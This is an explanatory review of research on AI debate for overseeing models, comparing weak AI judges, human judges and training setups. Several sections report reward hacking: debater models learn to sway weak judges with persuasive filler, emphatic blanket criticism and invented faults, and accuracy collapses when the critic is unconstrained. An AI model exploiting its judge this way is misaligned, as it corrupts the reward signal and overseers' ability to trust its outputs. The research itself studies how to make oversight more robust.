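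Researchers have tested AI judges in two kinds of experiment. In a labelling experiment, the judge rules on a set of debates and the researchers count the correct rulings, but no model learns from them. In a training experiment, the rulings are the debaters' reward, so the debaters have thousands of chances to learn how to mislead the judge. A judge that does well at labelling can therefore still be a poor overseer in training.

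### Judges who could not see the text

*Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that in many early labelling experiments, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the story, and the debaters could show the judge genuine quotations from it. Researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single debater argues for one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong.

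Results with AI judges were mixed. As Carro and colleagues recount, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models made weaker judges more accurate on the hidden stories, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used tasks such as maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate had a smaller lead over consultancy and did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. It could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

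Part of the earlier gain had probably come from the quotations, because a judge who hasn't read the story can learn something from any genuine quotation. When the judge can see a whole computer program, the debaters help only if they improve its understanding of the program. Developers can usually show the judge everything the model produced, so the 2024 Kenton study was closer to the situation in training.

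### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A stronger model wrote a solution. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. After further statements from both sides, a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct.

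In their version of consultancy, the model defended its own solution without a critic. Some earlier studies had made consultants argue for answers they would not have chosen, which made consultancy look worse than it had to.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves nearly everything. For the correct solutions,

F1 = 2 × (correct solutions accepted) / (all solutions accepted + all correct solutions)

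The same formula, with rejections in place of acceptances, gives an F1 for the wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.41, because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

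Debate clearly beat consultancy in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the solution itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
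| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions helps training more than rejecting fewer correct ones would, because rewarding a mistake does more harm than wasting a good example.

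### What the critic and the judge each need to do

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no more accurate than the judge, so it had no extra accuracy to pass on. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them. This is a common reason to expect AI oversight to work, but it did not predict where debate would help.

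The gpt-oss pairing shows the checking condition most clearly. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge had worked through the problem in 82% with no critic, 31% in debates, and 16% when it saw a single critique. Its macro-F1 hardly changed, so the critic had replaced some of the judge's own work without improving its verdicts.

Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairings were also the more capable ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added maths problems in a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and described the dividing line as a minimum level of capability in the judge. Five pairings are too few to separate these explanations, and the researchers present theirs as a hypothesis.

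The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's score, so developers could have used the critic's verdict directly and done about as well. That was possible in this experiment because the critic was free to agree with a good solution and got no reward for misleading anyone. In debate training, the critic is usually a copy of the model in training and is rewarded for winning. Developers then need a judge that can tell when the critic is wrong, and these labelling results provide little evidence about whether judges can do this.

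### One critique or a full debate

Statements after the first critique added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw one critique and judges who saw the full debate gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's macro-F1 was 66.1 when it saw only the solution, 69.2 after consultancy, 84.6 after a single critique and 83.3 after a full debate. Developers can therefore skip the rebuttals when labelling and save the computation.

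Giving the judge more to read doesn't alone explain the gain. With the larger Qwen pair, adding a second consultant improved the judge by 2.1 points, which could be chance. With the smaller pair, it made the judge 5.6 points worse.

Developers could instead spend the money on a better judge. With the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, the score was 80.1 when it was given only the solution and 84.7 when it was also given a critique. The small judge with a critique did better than the large judge without one. But the critic was also the large model, so in both cases developers pay for a large model to examine the solution.

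The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer's defence. When the researchers removed this and similar advice, the small judge did better in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They consider the lower figure more reliable. In the two pairings where debate seemed to make no difference, they can rule out only gains larger than about three to five points.

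Every pairing also used models from the same family. One reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* pointed out that such models may understand each other's arguments especially well but may also miss the same errors. The team thought the second effect was more likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

### People and models before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues had people and AI models judge the same kind of debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of human organs. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had paid for research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable.

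Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. In consultancy, one copy argued for one of the statements and the judge could ask questions.

The study divided 507 people among five conditions. The main result comes from one condition with about 92 people, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, with about 80 people, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

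The rise is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. The group would probably have improved even if some of them had changed their minds at random. Their 53 correct answers out of 92 are also not clearly better than guessing. But people in two other conditions also read a debate, before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, roughly 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after the debate, which is much harder to explain by chance.

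Discussion after the debate did not help. Combining people's separate votes looked better, and weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Confidence was generally a useful signal. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Developers who kept only those verdicts would pay for more than three judgements per label, and a quarter of the labels would still be wrong.

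| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse after both debate and consultancy, but only its decline after consultancy was significant.

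The models started far ahead of people, probably because the facts were in their training data. The human judges were not experts, and the researchers recruited them so that about half began with the wrong general belief about the subject. Such people can learn something new from a debate, but a model that already answers 85–93% of the questions correctly has much less to learn. A persuasive argument for the false statement can also lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

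To bring the starting points closer together, the researchers told the models to adopt a general belief about each subject, which was correct in half the cases. The commercial models then started at 50–54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, while the other three hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because the models were role-playing. They were told to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may depend on how they balanced the two instructions.

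The study therefore compares people who lacked the facts with models that had them or were simulating ignorance. It gives some reason to think that debate helps people, but only weak evidence that it helps them more than it would help a model that also lacked the facts. Tests on events too recent to be in the judge's training data would be fairer. Developers who wanted correct labels for these particular questions would get far better results from GPT-5.2 than from people, with or without a debate.

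### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Early attempts to make a judge more accurate by training the debaters failed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear improvement. Its debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about stories. Two studies in 2026 instead let the model choose its own answer and measured whether training made those answers better.

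For the smaller of the two, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition maths problems. One copy proposed a solution and another criticised it. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, which they expected to do worst, and with training on the true answers, which they expected to do best.

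Accuracy on new problems rose with all three methods, and debate ranked between the other two, as the researchers expected. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, the methods all did about equally well, because that judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. It condemned solutions harshly and emphatically whether or not they were correct, and the weak judge accepted its criticism. After the first 50 training steps of the longer debate format, this judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge did too, but the increase was slower.

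Solutions kept improving even though the judge rejected most of them. One likely reason is that the software compares each attempt's score with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose half the attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The average is then 15%, so correct attempts score 5 points above it on average and wrong ones 5 points below. With a good judge that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, the difference would be 35 points. The model can therefore still learn from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, but the signal is weak and may disappear if the critic gets any better at exploiting the judge.

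The researchers estimated that the debaters' computation cost $250 for a run of 100 steps with 512 debates each, or about half a cent per debate. The result comes from a single random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. They call the experiment an illustration.

### Holding accuracy steady against an AI judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model solved slightly fewer than that at the start of training but soon solved more.

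In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In debate, Bob wrote a critique before the judge decided. The same model played both parts and learned from both. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate, and each role's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six favoured Alice, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation. Her solutions filled up with text meant to influence the judge. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In debate, the judge remained about as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

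The difference between the peaks was small. Accuracy on new problems reached 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the performance gap. That percentage is rough, because only one run used the true answers. If its peak had been one point higher, the figure would be about 37%, and one point lower would make it about 57%.

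The steadiness of the result is more valuable than the two extra points. Developers without true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and checking for this used up much of the expert budget in the story-writing experiments described earlier. A method that stays near its peak could be checked less often.

Other simple ways to protect the judge did not work. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. Asking Alice to write her solution in short numbered steps also lowered accuracy.

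Exploits may spread easily to new problems because they don't depend on the problem. A phrase that sways the judge on one problem probably works on the next, whereas a model has to learn many separate pieces of maths to solve new problems. Consistent with this, Kenton and colleagues found that reward differed much less between training problems and new ones when it came from a model judge than when it came from the true answers.

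### Keeping the critic under control

Debate worked in this experiment only because the researchers kept Bob's critiques between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

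A 150-word limit is a crude way to stop Bob from overwhelming the judge, because he may need more words than that to explain a subtle error in a long proof.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend the method by pointing out that only Alice's first answer matters after training. They want Bob to attack as hard as he can, like a lawyer who argues a client's case whatever the facts, and they accept that he may sometimes lie as long as Alice's answers improve. The Wells results partly support them, since answers improved despite an unfair critic. But the collapse without a word limit shows that an unfair critic can also ruin the training.

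Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker still by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often invented faults, and the judge believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the standard judge. A reply had made no difference with the standard judge. These results partly agree with those of Elasky and colleagues, whose judges gained nothing from rebuttals. A reply may be worth adding mainly when the critic has learned to make false accusations and the judge can't recognise them unaided.

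It is less clear whether developers have to train the critic. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. But in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by picking the best of up to 20 attempts, and found that a fixed critic stopped accuracy from falling. Optimising the critic as well brought only small gains, which could have been due to chance. Their test used ten programming questions, and picking from 20 attempts puts far less pressure on a judge than a full training run. A fixed critic might work at first and then fail once the model has learned which faults the critic misses.

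Because Bob trained alongside Alice, only half of each batch improved her solutions. Keeping training stable also required cutting the learning rate to a quarter, so debate took longer to reach its peak. Both changes count against training competitiveness, though they require more computation rather than more of people's time.

A further experiment suggests that the judge is one reason debate falls short. Bob learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for matching the true answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge, a weaker model, to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge seldom changed its verdict.

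### What is left for people to judge

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI to take over most of the judging because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than anyone could read during training. They think people should design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong.

The training results give this plan some support on maths problems, but developers can check maths answers automatically and don't need a judge. None of these studies trained a model on questions of value or taste, where developers do need one. In the theory of debate, the judge is supposed to need to settle only the one disputed step. In the maths task, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so even when Bob found a real error in the reasoning, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself.

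None of the training studies used human judges. Carro and colleagues tested people only on labelling, with debaters that had never trained against them. Some of the tricks that worked on the AI judges would probably fail with a person, but Wen and colleagues showed that training can also produce arguments that mislead people. It is unknown whether a human judge would resist being misled for longer than Flash Lite did.

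The human audit would be affordable, at a small fraction of the cost of having people judge every debate. If an AI judge agreed with careful people on 85% of debates early in training, detecting a later fall to 80% would require people to judge about 440 debates at each of the two points. At 45 minutes per debate, each check would take 330 hours and cost $33,000.

Deciding what the audit should measure is harder. In the Wells experiment, the judge's verdicts got worse while the model's answers got better, and in the Google DeepMind baseline both got worse. An audit that only compared verdicts would flag both cases. People would have to assess the answers themselves to tell the two apart, and they may need help to do that on the tasks for which developers most want debate.
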